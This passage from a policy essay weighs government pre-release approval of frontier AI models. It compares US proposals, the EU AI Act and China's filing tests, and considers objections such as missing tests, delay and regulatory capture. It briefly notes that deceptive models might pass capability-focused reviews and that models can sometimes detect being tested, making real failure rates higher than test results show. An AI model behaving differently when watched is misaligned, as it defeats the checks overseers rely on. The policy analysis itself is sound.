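The government's review might well miss a deceptive model. The classified tests under the June order measure cyber ability, and a model can be deceptive without being unusually good at breaking into computers. The tests that Hassabis and Amodei propose would at least be aimed at deception.

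But a company that sets its own standard can also change it. If the developer relaxed its requirements and released the model after all, customers would have little way of knowing. Shelving the model would not stop competitors from releasing one with the same faults and taking the developer's customers. The developer could also still use the shelved model internally, where the incidents in Senator Banks's letter began. And nobody can tell from one failed model how many others passed when they shouldn't have. Finding that out would require someone other than the developer to rerun the tests.

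### How the EU and China handle the same models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and none of them requires approval. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model's weights from theft.

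No one has to approve the most capable general-purpose models before they go on sale in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, impose fines, and restrict or recall a model. It can therefore overrule a developer's decision to release a model, but this works poorly once people have downloaded the weights.

China comes closer to requiring approval. Its 2023 interim measures require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. In practice, officials can test the service and demand changes before they accept the filing, so the company has to wait for them. By the end of March 2025, companies had filed 346 services.

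China's 2024 technical standard sets the kind of pass marks that American plans lack. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, which discourages the company from passing by having the service refuse everything.

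China's system shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch if it knows what it wants to measure. Much of the Chinese review tests whether answers are politically acceptable, so a service could pass and still help someone attack a power grid. The filing rule also does not cover models a company keeps for its own research.

### The objections to requiring approval

The objection I find hardest to answer is that the necessary tests don't exist. Khan points out that no one has agreed on how to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that even the methods for cyber and biological dangers are unsettled. Tests can also miss rare failures that add up at scale. If a model behaves safely in 3 million independent test conversations, its developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in a million. At a billion conversations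 a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times daily. The real rate may be higher than the tests suggest, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

One reply is that an examiner can often test what a model is able to do, which is easier than predicting what it will do. If experts with full access can't get useful help with a biological weapon from the model, its behaviour in a billion conversations matters much less for that danger. This reply fails if the model can give such help, because the examiner then has to judge whether its safeguards will hold for as long as people keep attacking them.

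Supporters of approval also say that a legal requirement would give companies a reason to develop the missing tests, as it did for drugs. That is plausible, but until the tests exist, the regulator must either refuse every model or approve models on weak evidence. An approval requirement could sensibly begin with dangers examiners can already test for at least roughly, such as cyberattacks, and add loss of control when the methods improve.

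Delay is a more manageable problem. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year, the regulator would have on average between one and two reviews under way at a time if each review took 30 days, and about five if each took 90. A well-funded agency could handle either workload. However, companies tend to release models in clusters, and the workload would multiply if every significant update needed its own review.

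The wait also harms customers less than it does in medicine, since they can usually keep using the previous model. But 90 days is a long time in this industry. A developer that releases four models a year could have a successor ready by the end of the review.

Critics also fear that reviews would let foreign developers, above all Chinese ones, catch up. The strength of this objection depends on whether the government delays research or only release. A 30-day review before release need not slow research, because the developer can train its next model in the meantime. Each model would then come out 30 days later than it otherwise would have, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next.

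Amodei's proposed wait before using a new model to help build the next one is different because it could repeat with each generation. Suppose an American company is 180 days ahead of a rival and both produce a new generation every 180 days. If the wait adds 60 to 90 days to each of the American company's generations, its lead disappears after two or three generations. This is the worst case, since the company can do other work while it waits. To address this problem, Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. If neither works, a long wait would be hard to justify to anyone who thinks the United States must stay ahead.

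An approval rule could treat foreign and American companies equally by applying to every model distributed in the United States, but it could not easily stop Americans from downloading weights published abroad.

Critics also complain that the largest companies are asking for rules that only they can afford to follow. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would bend the regulator to its own benefit. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found in July that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. Critics could take that agreement as further evidence of capture.

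The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, but the details of the exemption matter. Under the FRONTIER Act, the strictest tier covers only companies that have both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A company that had spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would fall outside that tier, even though its unreleased model could be as dangerous as those of the companies it covers.

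The bill's computing threshold has a similar flaw. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department may raise that number but not lower it. Yet developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and the bill would no longer necessarily cover models with those abilities.

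A government that can block a model can use this power against companies it dislikes or opinions it wants to suppress. Londoño thinks an FDA-style regime would invite this, but he considers the informal process of summer 2026 even worse and calls it "a licensing system in disguise". In his account, the government relied on verbal evidence, published no standard for what would make a model safe enough, and used a power nobody had expected it to use. An agency acting under a statute would have to give reasons and answer criticism.

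I think this weakens the objection considerably, because companies faced a government veto even without a formal approval law. Amodei's June plan would limit that power to four dangers and add protections against favouritism. A law could also set a deadline for each decision and let the company appeal to a court. Secrecy would still be a problem, because the most useful tests of cyber and biological ability may have to stay classified, and a company can't easily contest a failed test if it isn't allowed to see the questions.
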